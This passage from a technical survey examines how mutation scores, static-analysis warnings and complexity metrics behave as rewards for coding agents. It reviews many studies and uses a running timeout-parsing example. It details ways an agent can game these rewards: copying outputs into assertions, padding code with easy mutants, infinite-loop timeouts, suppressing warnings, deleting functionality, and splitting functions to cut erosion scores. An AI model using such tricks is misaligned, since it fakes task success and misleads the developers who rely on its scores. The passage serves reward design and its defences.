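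On a set of short Python problems, the trained model's test suites were shorter than those of CodeRM-8B, an existing test-writing model, and killed more mutants (74.0% compared with 45.5%). The gain was much smaller when the tests were used to choose the best of ten candidate programs for each problem, where accuracy improved by 3.05% over the best existing method.

Rewarding a model for its whole suite's score works less well than rewarding the individual tests that contribute most to it. *Ockhamareto* (2026) reports that rewarding the whole suite raised a model's score from 14.5% to 18.9%, while the average suite grew from 2.53 to 3.43 tests. The score per test fell slightly, from 5.7 to 5.5 percentage points, so most of the gain could have come from writing more tests instead of better ones. The paper's own method, which rewards individual tests, reached 49.9% with an average of 2.60 tests.

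In these experiments, the models wrote tests for code they had been given. A coding agent writes both the tests and the code that the tool mutates, so it has more ways to raise the score.

### Raising the score without better tests

An agent can kill a large share of the mutants without considering whether any output is right. The simplest way is to run its function on many inputs and copy the outputs into assertions. Feedback can make this easier. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* describes a 2025 system that lists the surviving mutants in the model's prompt, which shows the model exactly which behaviour its tests don't yet check. An extreme version is a test that compares the source file with a saved copy of its text. It kills every mutant, including the equivalent ones, and fails after any future edit.

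An agent can also raise its mutation score by changing the code. If its tests kill 6 of 10 mutants, and it adds an unnecessary helper function with ten easy mutants that its tests all kill, the score rises to 80%. It can also leave out code whose mutants are hard to kill. In the longer timeout fix, for example, a tool that changes text constants will alter the error message for `"300s"`, and only a test of the exact wording will kill that mutant. The version without the message scores higher. Google's tool avoids some of this by not mutating code such as logging statements.

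An agent can also inflate its mutation score through timeouts if the tool counts them as kills. It can write a loop that runs forever after almost any small change, then add a test that calls the function and checks nothing. Leaving timeouts out of the count removes this reward but also discards some mutants that the tests would have caught legitimately.

### Held-back operators and reference solutions

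One possible defence is to train the agent with some mutation operators and evaluate it with others, which would expose an agent that had learned to kill only particular kinds of mutant. Canedo cites earlier work that used one tool to improve tests and a different one to check the improvement. But Petrović and colleagues found that tests usually kill either all the mutants on a line or none of them, so new operators applied to the same lines may mostly give the same results.

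Holding back mutation operators for evaluation also fails to counter pinning. Suppose training uses the first three mutants in the timeout table, and evaluation adds the fourth. An agent with sound tests for the missing key and the valid value scores three out of four in the evaluation, while an agent that also requires `"300s"` to give 30 scores four out of four.

A trusted reference solution is a stronger defence. As with properties, the grader discards any test that fails on the reference. It then counts how many mutants of the reference the remaining tests kill. The pinning test fails on the one-line fix, so it gets no credit. A test that compares the source file with a saved copy fails too. Padding the code or leaving out error messages no longer helps, because the mutants don't come from the agent's code. The grader can also screen out equivalent mutants once per task and use the same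 set for every attempt, which makes the comparison fairer and takes less work.

The reference can also cause false alarms, because sound tests from the agent will fail on it if they import a constant that exists only in the agent's version of the code. And tests can kill all of the reference's non-equivalent mutants from common operators without trying a malformed value, as the one-line fix showed.

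To close that gap, the grader could add the catch-all version of `read_timeout` to the mutants by hand, or have a language model write plausible wrong solutions, as Yu and colleagues did for SWE-bench. Only a test that requires an error for a malformed value would kill the catch-all version. If the grader also requires the agent's code to pass the agent's own tests, an agent that submits the faulty patch can't get full marks. This method needs a reference solution, which exists for training tasks built from issues that developers have already fixed, but not for new requests.

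## Static analysis

A static analyser looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, so it needs no reference solution, tests or generated inputs. In the faulty timeout patch, Pylint, a common Python analyser, warns that `except Exception` is too broad, on the line that contains the fault. But an agent can remove the warning without fixing the fault, and analysers give no useful warning for most real bugs.

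### Kinds of analyser

Linters check code against rules about style and common mistakes. Pylint (for Python) and ESLint (for JavaScript) report problems such as unused variables, undefined names and overly broad exception handlers. Linters are fast because most of their rules examine one small piece of code at a time.

Type checkers infer what kind of value each expression can have and report uses that don't fit. For example, `cfg.get("timeout")` returns `None` if the key is missing, so a type checker such as Pyright will report an error if an agent passes the result straight to `int`. It reports no error in the timeout patch because both branches return an integer.

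Data-flow analysers follow values through the program. *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors* (Tomassi and Rubio-González, 2021) describes a bug in a Java project where a variable stays empty unless debug logging is on. One function passes the variable to a second, which passes it to a third, which crashes. Facebook's analyser Infer finds this bug even though no single function looks wrong. Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer* (2017) explains that the tool summarizes what each function might do and reuses the summary at every call instead of analysing the function again.

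Security scanners look for code that an attacker could exploit. Bandit matches risky patterns in Python, such as a call to `eval`, which runs text as code. CodeQL converts a program into a database that includes its data-flow graphs (*Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026), then runs queries on it. A query might look for text that travels from a web request into a database command. SonarQube combines several kinds of analysis and reports probable bugs, security problems and "code smells", which are patterns that make code harder to maintain.

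### Scoring a single change

A mature project may already have thousands of warnings, so the total after an agent's change mostly reflects other people's work. A grader can score the change alone by running the analyser before and after it and comparing the findings.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, compared static analysis warnings before and after about 300,000 commits. They treated two warnings as the same if the rule and message matched and the line numbers were close, since inserting a line shifts everything below it. They counted a new warning as introduced only if it was on a line the commit had changed, and counted a warning as fixed if it appeared only in the earlier version.

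On this measure, the timeout patch introduces one warning and the one-line fix introduces none, so the score ranks them correctly, which the visible test couldn't do. But the method can miss problems that a patch causes outside the lines it changes. If an agent deletes a constant that another line still uses, the warning about an undefined name appears on the unchanged line, so it doesn't count. If that line is in another file, it isn't checked at all, because Liu and colleagues analysed only the files that each commit had modified.

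Giving credit for removed warnings is less reliable. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (2026) tested analysers on real import bugs and their repairs. In controlled versions of the code, Pylint reported all 30 cases of modules importing each other in a circle, but its warning disappeared after only 9 of the repairs. Pyright reported all 48 missing imports, and its warning disappeared after 18 of the repairs. For example, a programmer can make a circular import harmless by delaying it until the program needs the module, but the analyser can still find the circle. A reward for removing the warning would have given nothing to most of these correct repairs. It could also give credit wrongly, because Tomassi and Rubio-González found that an edit often made an unrelated warning disappear. A warning's disappearance is therefore weak evidence that the analyser had found the bug.

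### Removing the warning from the timeout patch

Suppose the reward subtracts something for each new warning. The agent sees Pylint's complaint and rewrites the handler:

```python
def read_timeout(cfg):
    try:
        return int(cfg["timeout"])
    except (KeyError, ValueError):
        return 30
```

The handler now catches only specific exceptions, so Pylint no longer flags it as too broad. But `int("300s")` raises a `ValueError`, and the function still returns 30 without reporting the error.

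| Version of the handler | Result for `"300s"` | Broad-exception warning |
|---|---|---|
| `except Exception` | 30 (wrong) | Yes |
| `except Exception` with a comment that suppresses the warning | 30 (wrong) | No |
| `except (KeyError, ValueError)` | 30 (wrong) | No |
| `except KeyError` | Error (right) | No |

The rewrite is a slight improvement, because the new handler lets through the `TypeError` that `int` raises when the configuration contains an empty value. But for malformed text, the agent has removed the only visible sign of the fault.

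A stricter rule could flag any handler that turns a `ValueError` into a fixed value without logging the error. That would catch the rewritten patch, but it would also flag the helper `is_integer` from the property-based tests, which is supposed to return `False` when it catches a `ValueError`. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each function should do with bad input.

### Whether warnings mark real bugs

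Researchers have tested analysers by running them on old program versions that contain known bugs. Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran three popular analysers on 594 bugs from 15 Java projects and checked by hand every warning that seemed to match a bug. The analysers missed the large majority of the bugs, and *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) puts the share they found at 4.5%. The three tools mostly found different bugs, and some of the bugs they missed were specific to what the program did and fitted no general pattern.

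The 2019 paper also tested SpotBugs, a Java analyser, on bugs fixable by changing one statement. SpotBugs flagged the buggy line for about 12% of them, but it produced more than 200 million warnings with every rule switched on. The 12% figure overstates how many bugs it found, because a warning on the right line may be about something else.

Specialized tools do better on the bugs they target. Tomassi and Rubio-González ran five analysers on 102 real Java crashes caused by null values. Together the tools found 30, among more than 500,000 warnings about null values. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* tested six analysers on 192 vulnerabilities in C programs, and the tools missed between 47% and 80%. Combining them reduced the misses to between 30% and 69% but flagged another 15% of all functions.

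More recent tools have improved on this, at least for security. *PyFlow* (2026) compared nine tools on 108 published vulnerabilities in Python projects. Pattern-matching tools found 11.9% to 26.9% of them, while the PyFlow tool, which follows data between functions, found 48.1% with a precision of 71.2%. However, it is slow for use in training. With a limit of ten minutes per program, it finished analysing 159 of 206 program versions.

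All of these figures probably understate how useful analysers are to programmers. If a programmer runs a linter and corrects an undefined name before committing, that bug never enters a collection of known bugs. Better rules might also catch more defects. Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) summarizes a study in which Mehrpour and LaToza rewrote problems found in code review as rules, and concluded that static analysis might detect up to three quarters of defects. But somebody has to write those rules, and it is easier to write one after seeing the defect.

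*SPLASH* (2026) points out that scanners are good at flagging dangerous code, but a missing input check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

### Whether code with more warnings has more bugs

An analyser that rarely marks the bug itself could still predict defects if careless programmers leave both warnings and bugs. Suppose 45 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the rate from the follow-up study, and 91 introduce a warning, the rate Liu and colleagues found for AI-written commits. If analysers marked 4.5% of bugs, as in the Java study, only about 2 of the 1,000 changes would have a warning that pointed to the actual fault. If warnings were unrelated to faults, about 4 of the 91 flagged changes would still be faulty. Warnings are useful predictors only if the number of faulty changes among those 91 is clearly higher than that, whether or not the warnings point to the right lines.

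Older evidence suggests that static analysis doesn't do much better. Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi studied 33 Apache Java projects in *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults* (2019), using the SZZ algorithm to trace about 27,000 faults. Classes with SonarQube warnings were no more prone to faults than classes without them, but were slightly more likely to change. SonarQube's labels for the type and severity of a problem often failed to match what happened to the code. Three projects supplied 81% of the faults, though, so the result may depend heavily on them.

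*Are automated static analysis tools worth it?* (Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski, 2021) examined warnings from PMD, another Java analyser. Files in which a change introduced a bug had fewer warnings than the rest of the project, which the researchers attribute to a general decline in warnings over time. The difference in warning density between changes that introduced bugs and other changes was negligible.

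Lenarduzzi and colleagues also describe an earlier study with a more favourable result. Falessi and colleagues trained models on one industrial project and estimated that programmers could have avoided 20% of its faults by not breaking SonarQube's rules. This estimate assumes that removing the warning would also have removed the fault, and the rewritten timeout handler shows how that assumption can fail.

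It's unclear from data on agents' code whether static-analysis warnings predict later fixes. Xia and Miller, who found that agents' lines needed more corrective maintenance, also ran Semgrep, a security scanner, on each commit. Per changed line, agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people did, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. But Xia and Miller didn't test whether the lines with warnings were the ones that needed fixing. They did test whether agents' code needed more extra maintenance in projects with more overall SonarQube debt. The estimate was positive, but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

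None of this evidence compares several attempts at one task. In that comparison, a file's old warnings cancel out, just as its history does.

### Warnings in agents' code

Liu and colleagues collected commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories. The commits introduced 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were security problems. The most common issue was broad exception handling, the pattern in the timeout patch, with 41,374 cases. It made up 14.9% of issues in Python code. In a web-archiving program, Claude Code wrote a handler that ignored every error in loading a file, and somebody fixed it within hours.

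Two people checked a sample of 99 issues and judged that the analyser had described the code correctly in 85.9% of them. A correctly reported issue, such as an unused variable, may never cause any trouble.

The study had no comparison group of human commits, so it can't show that assistants write worse code than people. The assistants' commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added more correctness and security problems than they removed.

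Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The figure was nearly the same for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). If people removed issues at a steady pace, far fewer of the old ones would remain. So most removals probably happen soon after the commit, although the age groups also contain different projects.

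A warning that stays in the code doesn't show that a defect appeared later. People usually repair a fault once they notice it, which removes the warning, so the most harmful issues may be among the 77.3% that disappeared. For example, the agent Devin passed an undefined variable to a function in a popular web-scraping tool, which made the program fail whenever that code ran. A maintainer removed the faulty code after 42 days. In another project, Devin requested a web page without setting a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the server didn't respond. That line has been there since December 2024 and may never have caused a problem. Many issues also disappear for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the deletion of a feature.

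Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran SonarQube on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one issue. Of the 1,190 issues, only 48 were in SonarQube's "bug" category, and 23 of those were calls with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program. The study didn't compare the agents' fixes with human ones or follow the code after the merge.

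Copilot's fixes had an average of 2.2 issues each and Devin's had 1.0, but longer changes contain more code that can be flagged. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the issues by the number of lines changed, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant. This is the study's most useful result for reward design, because it means a reward based on the raw count would mostly penalize long changes, including careful ones. Dividing by length fixes that but lets an agent lower its rate by adding harmless lines.

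### Analyser scores as rewards

Pylint's overall score has this second weakness. By default, it is

*s* = 10 − 10 × (5*e* + *w* + *r* + *c*) / *n*,

where *e*, *w*, *r* and *c* are the numbers of errors, warnings, refactoring suggestions and style violations, and *n* is the number of statements. One warning costs 0.2 points in a file of 50 statements and 0.02 in a file of 500.

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly refining a partly blank draft, with *s*/10 as the whole reward. They calculated the reward only for code that Python could parse. They wanted an alternative to tests because the models failed nearly all the tests on hard tasks, and models learn very little from a reward that is almost always zero. They then measured the share of problems on which three separate attempts all passed the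 tests.

| Model and reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffuCoder, tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder, Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| DiffuCoder, any code at all | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Dream-Coder, tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder, Pylint | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |

The Pylint reward beat the test reward by 13 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. But a reward for producing any code at all, good or bad, achieved most of that gain. The difference therefore probably comes more from how badly the test reward worked for this model than from the value of Pylint's advice. On the other two benchmarks, and for the other model, the Pylint reward made little difference. It did cut the time per attempt from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds.

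Other developers combine an analyser with tests. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used

*R* = 0.6 *R*_func + 0.4 *R*_sec,

where *R*_sec starts at 1 and falls when Bandit finds something risky. *R*_func is 0.2 if the program parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes. They tried this on a small model and evaluated it on 20 problems. Bandit flagged nothing in any of the programs, so the evaluation couldn't show whether the security term helps. The best version of the model passed at least one test on one problem.

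The formula is flawed because an agent that can't solve the problem safely can score higher by printing one fixed word than by submitting an unsafe solution. Printing the word passes no tests but gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, while a program that passes every test with the lowest security score gets only 0.6.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) combined unit tests for function with program analysis for quality. This combination did better on function, on security and on both together than a version that used unit tests for both. That is a reason to include an analyser in the reward, but the comparison covered only newly generated code, not the repairs people later had to make.

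Even a small penalty for warnings can have a large effect under GRPO, which calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose eight attempts at the timeout task all pass the tests. Four use `except Exception` and lose 0.02 for the warning, and four use `except (KeyError, ValueError)` and lose nothing. The rewards are 0.98 and 1, so the mean is 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if four attempts had failed every test and four had passed. Training would push the agent strongly from the first handler to the second, although both are faulty.

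### Clean reports for bad code

The easiest way to remove a warning is to suppress it. In SonarQube, a programmer can add the comment `//NOSONAR` to a line of Java to hide every warning there, or use an annotation to hide one rule's warnings throughout a function or class. Suppression has legitimate uses. For example, *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a SonarQube warning is correct, then repairs the code or suppresses the warning. The agent's instructions favour the comment because an annotation on a whole class could also hide warnings about code added later. But an agent that loses reward for warnings has a reason to decide that they are all mistaken. There is little evidence on how often agents do this in training.

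An agent can also avoid an analyser's warnings by deleting the code that triggers them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) gives an example in which a model's code let users reach files they shouldn't. After the researchers applied a technique for generating safer code, the result had no vulnerability and would have passed every security check, but it was useless for the task.

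Sijwali and Saha's comparison of three models, made before their training experiment, shows a similar pattern:

| Model | No security findings | Passes all tests | Code parses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.7% | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99.5% | 7.6% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 96.3% | 14.3% | 83.4% |

The model that solved the fewest problems had the best security results, probably because a scanner finds little to flag in broken programs.

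### Defences

Suppression of warnings is the simplest problem to prevent. The grader can keep the analyser's settings where the agent can't edit them, and either run it with suppression comments disabled or count each new one as a warning. Developers have to check how each tool handles these comments. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found that one scanning system built on Semgrep ignores them, while another omits the suppressed findings from its report without saying so. The analyser's version and rules should also stay fixed during training, as they did for Ouyang and colleagues, because otherwise the same code could earn different rewards at different times.

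Against useless code, Masud and colleagues recommend using correctness as a filter before any secondary score. A simple version is

*R* = *T* × (1 − λ*W*),

where *T* is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 otherwise, *W* is 1 if the change introduces a warning, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The program that prints one word now gets nothing. The filter is only as good as the tests, however, so an agent can still delete any feature that they don't cover. It also doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying a small penalty when every attempt passes. Some variants of the algorithm leave out the division by the standard deviation, which keeps a small penalty small.

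Developers can also choose rules whose violations are nearly always faults, such as undefined names and calls with the wrong number of arguments. The obvious way to satisfy these rules is to correct the code. Counting each rule once per change would also limit how much a few bad commits can dominate the total. In Liu and colleagues' data, the 28,931 correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, an average of more than 17 each.

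The rule against broad handlers is a poor fit for this list because an agent can satisfy it without fixing anything. A grader could still use the warning to choose tests, without attaching a reward to the warning itself. When an attempt adds a handler that catches every exception, the grader can generate malformed inputs for that function and compare the results with those of the old code. The agent would then lose reward for returning 30 when given `"300s"`. If the grader ran the same test on every attempt at the task, the agent couldn't avoid this penalty by rewording the handler.

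## Maintainability metrics

Maintainability metrics estimate how hard code will be to understand and change. They might predict defects because programmers and agents should make more mistakes in code they find hard to follow. The metrics are quick to compute and need no tests. But the faulty timeout patch scores as very simple, and much of the metrics' apparent success at predicting faults comes from longer code having more faults.

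### What the metrics count

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) describes it as the number of branches plus one, where a branch is any point where the code can go one of two ways, such as an `if`, a loop or an `and`.

Cognitive complexity increases with nesting. Three `if` statements in a row score 3, but three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Both versions have a cyclomatic complexity of 4.

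Halstead volume measures how much code there is to read. It is

*V* = *N* log₂ η,

where *N* is the number of operators and operands in the code and η is the number of different ones. The statement `x = x + 1` contains five, of which four are different, so its volume is 5 × 2 = 10.

Duplication is the share of lines that repeat code elsewhere in the project. Duplicated code can cause defects when somebody fixes one copy and forgets the others. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) defines verbosity as the share of lines that are duplicated or match any of 137 wordy patterns.

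They also define an erosion index, which measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function *f* has a complexity mass,

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where CC is cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is the number of source lines. The index is the share of mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = Σ mass(*f*) over functions with CC(*f*) > 10 / Σ mass(*f*) over all functions.

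Suppose `read_timeout` shares a file with two other functions. One has a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, so its mass is 12 × √36 = 72. The other has a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, so its mass is 16. The faulty patch's version of `read_timeout` has a complexity of 2 and five lines, so its mass is about 4.5. Only the function with a complexity of 12 is over the limit, so the file's erosion is 72 / 92.5, or 0.78.

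The table compares the patch with the one-line fix and with a more careful fix that raises a clear error for malformed values.

| Version of `read_timeout` | Cyclomatic | Cognitive | Lines | Erosion of the file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One-line fix | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| Faulty patch | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.78 |
| Fix with a clear error | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.78 |

All three versions are far below any usual limit. Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity can't separate the faulty patch from the careful fix, because both contain one exception handler and neither metric measures what the handler does. The faulty patch gets a better erosion score than the one-line fix, because an extra branch in a simple function increases the total mass but not the mass in complex functions.

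### Size and faults

Many early studies found more faults in complex classes (units of code that group data with the functions that use it). But a large class also tends to have more branches, more links to other classes and more mistakes. A metric could therefore predict faults only because it rises with class size.

In *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) tested whether class size explained the association between metrics and faults in a C++ telecommunications framework. They counted a class as faulty if it had caused a failure in the field, so the faults were ones that earlier checks had missed. When they analyzed each metric alone, they found the same associations with faults as earlier researchers had, but none remained after they controlled for class size.

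Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to controlling for class size, arguing that size isn't a confounder because it doesn't come causally before the other metrics. If links to other classes make a class longer, and the extra length leads to mistakes, then holding size constant removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) note in *Does class size matter?* that the original result came from a single framework with 174 classes. They repeated the analysis on 23 systems, using different statistical methods. Size consistently mediated the relationship with defects for only one of the seven metrics they tested, the number of links to other classes. For the others, the result varied from system to system. Size is therefore a common explanation for these correlations, but not for all of them.

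Researchers also disagree about whether complexity predicts anything beyond what size does for individual functions. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) cites Landman and colleagues, who argued that the overlap with size is mainly a problem for whole files and classes, and that cyclomatic complexity can predict maintenance trouble in single functions. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) reports the opposing view that other metrics are useful only to the extent that they correlate with size. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found that the number of decisions closely tracked the number of executable lines in one mature library, at about one decision for every four lines (adjusted R² of 0.925). It compares the two measures to noisy readings of the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Centigrade.

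Class size, like a file's history, does little to help rank eight attempts at one task. The attempts may differ by only a few lines, and those lines may be input checks that make one attempt safer.

### Building on agents' code

A more direct way to measure maintainability is to ask somebody to change the code and see whether they succeed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou et al., 2026) does this with a framework called CodeThread, which turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps.

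The experiment starts with a project just before its developers fixed an issue. The bodies of the functions that the fix will change are deleted, and an agent rewrites them from a description. Its version must pass the tests for existing behaviour and still fail the tests for the issue, which shows that it has restored the old behaviour without also fixing the issue. An agent then tries to fix the issue twice, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the developers' own. The hidden tests and the model making the fix are the same both times.

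The experiment used four benchmarks and four models from 2025 and early 2026. Agents solved fewer issues when they started from agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop in success rate was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro (from 45.2% to 32.0%, both rounded). The average drop was about 8 points for refactoring tasks and 4 for bug fixes. Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once per task and could compare only 16 tasks across all models on one benchmark, so some of the individual differences may be due to chance.

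To find out what caused the drop, they looked at cases where an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. In 64.7% of the 405 such cases with complete data, the agent succeeded only from the human code. They fitted a logistic regression to predict which starting point led to success, using the differences between the agent's and the developers' versions of the rewritten functions. They also included features of the later fix, task difficulty, the model and the benchmark. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means the feature favours the human starting point.

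| Feature of the rewritten functions | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Difference in cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Difference in cognitive complexity | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Difference in Halstead volume | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| Difference in logical lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Input/error-contract drift | **1.83** | 1.15–2.92 |

None of the complexity and size metrics predicted the outcome, but moderate effects remain possible because the intervals are wide, partly because the metrics overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate in a regression. Input/error-contract drift, meaning that the agent's version accepted different inputs or handled errors differently, did predict the outcome. When it was present, the odds that only the human starting point would succeed were 1.83 times as high, which would raise a 58% chance to about 72%.

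In the regression, the human starting point was also more likely to win when the fix built on agent code added more lines than the fix built on human code. A grader couldn't use that information, because the later fix doesn't exist yet when the agent submits its code.

A language model identified the drift by comparing the two versions. It looked for added or missing input checks, different error handling, and "silent fallbacks", where the code replaces bad input with a default and carries on, as the timeout patch does. A person checked 50 of the model's decisions about whether a case was drift and agreed with 48, but could see the model's answer and reasoning. With labels from a different model, the odds ratio was 1.70.

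In one example, the developers' version of a C function returned zero when an operation failed, to signal the failure to the rest of the program. The agent's version searched the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the error and kept going. Existing tests didn't catch the difference, but it made a test of the later fix fail.

However, drift explains only a small part of the problem. The regression's McFadden R² was 0.069, where 0 means the features add nothing to the prediction and 1 means they predict every case. Patel and colleagues also had a model examine 262 cases where only the human starting point worked and the agent's rewrite differed in more than style. The difference remained unchanged after the later fix in 85.9% of these cases, but the model traced the failure to it in only 54 (20.6%) and judged 195 failures to be unrelated.

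Some of those 54 may not be defects that users would notice. The projects' developers wrote the later tests for their own code, so a harmless difference could also make a test fail. The evidence is still unusually relevant because the agent's code had passed every available test, and the failures appeared only when somebody built on it.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, varied the metrics directly by making six pairs of repositories that behaved the same but differed in complexity and in the number of SonarQube warnings. They had agents clean up messy code for some pairs and make clean code worse for others. Claude Code then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs in total.

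In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, agents used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on cleaner code and returned to files they had already edited 34% less often, but their pass rate was no different. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube, so they had no obvious interest in that last result. However, their hidden tests covered the requested behaviour, so the agents could have introduced more latent defects in the messy code undetected.

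### Erosion over successive requirements

Two steps may be too few for complexity to do much harm. Some benchmarks, such as SWE-CI, follow longer series of changes to existing projects. Orlanski and colleagues instead have an agent start from an empty folder and keep extending its own program.

The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that writes Python-only logic throughout the first version will have to undo much of it later.

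The instructions describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose its own design. It never sees the tests. At each new stage, it builds on its own code rather than a clean solution, but it no longer has the earlier conversation.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the worst function grew from 27.5 to 69. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function with a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last stage, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity to 92. The function handled seven command-line options, each with its own nearly identical pair of branches, and the agent never moved the shared logic into a helper.

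For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.34 in the repositories and 0.68 in the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in only 53% of the repositories. The repositories range from hobby programs to large frameworks, so they aren't a close match for the benchmark's tasks, but the gap is large.

Telling three GPT models to avoid a list of bad habits initially reduced erosion by 34% to 58%. But code quality generally still got worse as the programs grew, and the share of stages where the program passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

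Orlanski and colleagues calculated how well several measures at one stage correlated with the pass rate and cost of the next. The benchmark clearly shows that agents' code becomes more eroded, but it provides little evidence that erosion causes the next failure.

| Measure | Next stage's pass rate | Next stage's cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | −0.046 | 0.218 |
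| Highest cyclomatic complexity | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Duplication | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

The number of lines of code predicted both outcomes best, as the older studies of size would suggest. Of the other versions of the erosion formula tested, the one that best predicted the pass rate gave more weight to lines of code, but its correlation was only −0.136. The result for lines of code may overstate the effect of length, because programs are longest in the late stages, when the most requirements have accumulated.

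No agent passed every stage of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of stages. The near-zero correlation for erosion therefore isn't simply due to a lack of failures to predict.

### Showing agents their complexity scores

In November 2026, Chapados and colleagues published an experiment that deliberately lowered erosion. After each turn in which an agent changed code, a tool sent it a list of the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, with instructions to reduce each to 6 or less. A comparison group got the same general advice about readable code at the same points, but no measurements.

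They tested four models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on three benchmarks. On SlopCodeBench, the agents reworked 87% to 94% of the functions on the list, and erosion almost disappeared. The table shows the effect of the complexity reports compared with the advice alone.

| Model | Erosion with advice alone | Change with reports | Change after merging helpers back | Change in hidden-test pass rate (points) |
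|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.424 | −0.044 | +1.9 (−0.7 to +4.5) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.527 | −0.076 | −1.4 (−4.2 to +1.4) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.043 | −0.029 | +1.5 (−6.1 to +9.1) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | −0.063 | 0.0 (−2.8 to +2.8) |

Hidden-test results didn't detectably improve for any model. The average change across the four models was +0.3 points (interval −1.2 to +1.8), so a large average benefit on this benchmark is unlikely. One analysis found a small loss of correctness on SlopCodeBench when the agents also got reports about lines their tests didn't run.

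The results were similar on Commit0, where agents rebuild Python libraries from their specifications. Erosion fell significantly for all four models, and correctness did not detectably change. On SWE-EVO, where agents update existing projects, the reductions were smaller and less certain because most of the code existed before the agents started.

The fourth column of the table shows how much of the improvement came from splitting functions. In the earlier example, the function with a complexity of 12 has 11 branches. An agent can split it into two functions with six and five branches, giving them complexities of 7 and 6. Both are under the limit of 10, so the file's erosion drops from 0.78 to zero, although every branch is still there.

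To check for this, Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were part of its caller. For three of the models on SlopCodeBench, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained, across both the complexity and combined reports. On Commit0, 3% to 46% remained for the four models. These figures don't measure exactly how much the splitting contributed, because the adjustment was also applied to the comparison group and merged sensible helpers that the libraries' original developers had written.

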